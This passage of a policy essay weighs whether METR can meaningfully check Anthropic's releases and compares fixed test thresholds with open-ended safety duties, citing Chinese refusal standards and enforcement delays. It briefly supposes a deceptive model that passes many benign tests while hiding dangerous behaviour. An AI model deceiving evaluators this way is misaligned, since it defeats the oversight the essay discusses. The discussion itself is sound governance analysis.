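Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

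METR's willingness to publish criticism is a partial answer. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. It also discloses its working conditions. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) reported that it had ten business days of access to the model, that the agreement was unpaid, and that Anthropic had the right to edit the summary. But this honesty doesn't give METR the power to stop a release. In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. That should help them find problems, but Anthropic still chooses whether to grant the access.

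### Fixed thresholds or open-ended duties

A fixed threshold is easier to check because an official can repeat the test, and it gives small companies a target. The usual objection is that companies will do only the minimum and ignore risks that aren't on the list.

Chinese models refuse far more political questions than the standard requires, which complicates the objection that developers will do only the minimum to comply. They may refuse so many because officials test them with questions the company hasn't seen. Developers are more likely to do the minimum on risks that officials rarely test, and asking unannounced questions about those risks might help more than raising the pass mark.

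Open-ended duties can cover dangers that the rules' writers didn't foresee, as well as risks that are hard to test with a list of questions. A deceptive model could give 1,000 harmless answers, so even a precise score such as 99% would not be very reassuring. A developer or evaluator who has to look for dangerous behavior can devise a new test when the old one stops working.

It is hard to decide whether the developer has done enough. Even METR's specialists, with confidential data, were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence on automated research. A national authority with fewer experts would probably find it harder. Prabhakar and colleagues avoid the problem in their comparison of national policies by scoring only what the documents provide, and they warn that a commitment isn't proof of compliance.

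For AI-enabled disinformation, OCPL suggests a middle option in which officials adjust the tolerable level through periodic campaigns. This would let officials respond quickly to new tactics, but companies wouldn't know in advance what counted as good enough.

A numerical requirement is also useful only if somebody enforces it. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 will be enforced, partly because Chinese companies replace their models so quickly. A passing score may describe a version that few people still use. American reviewers have the same problem. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models in November, two months after evaluating a newer one.
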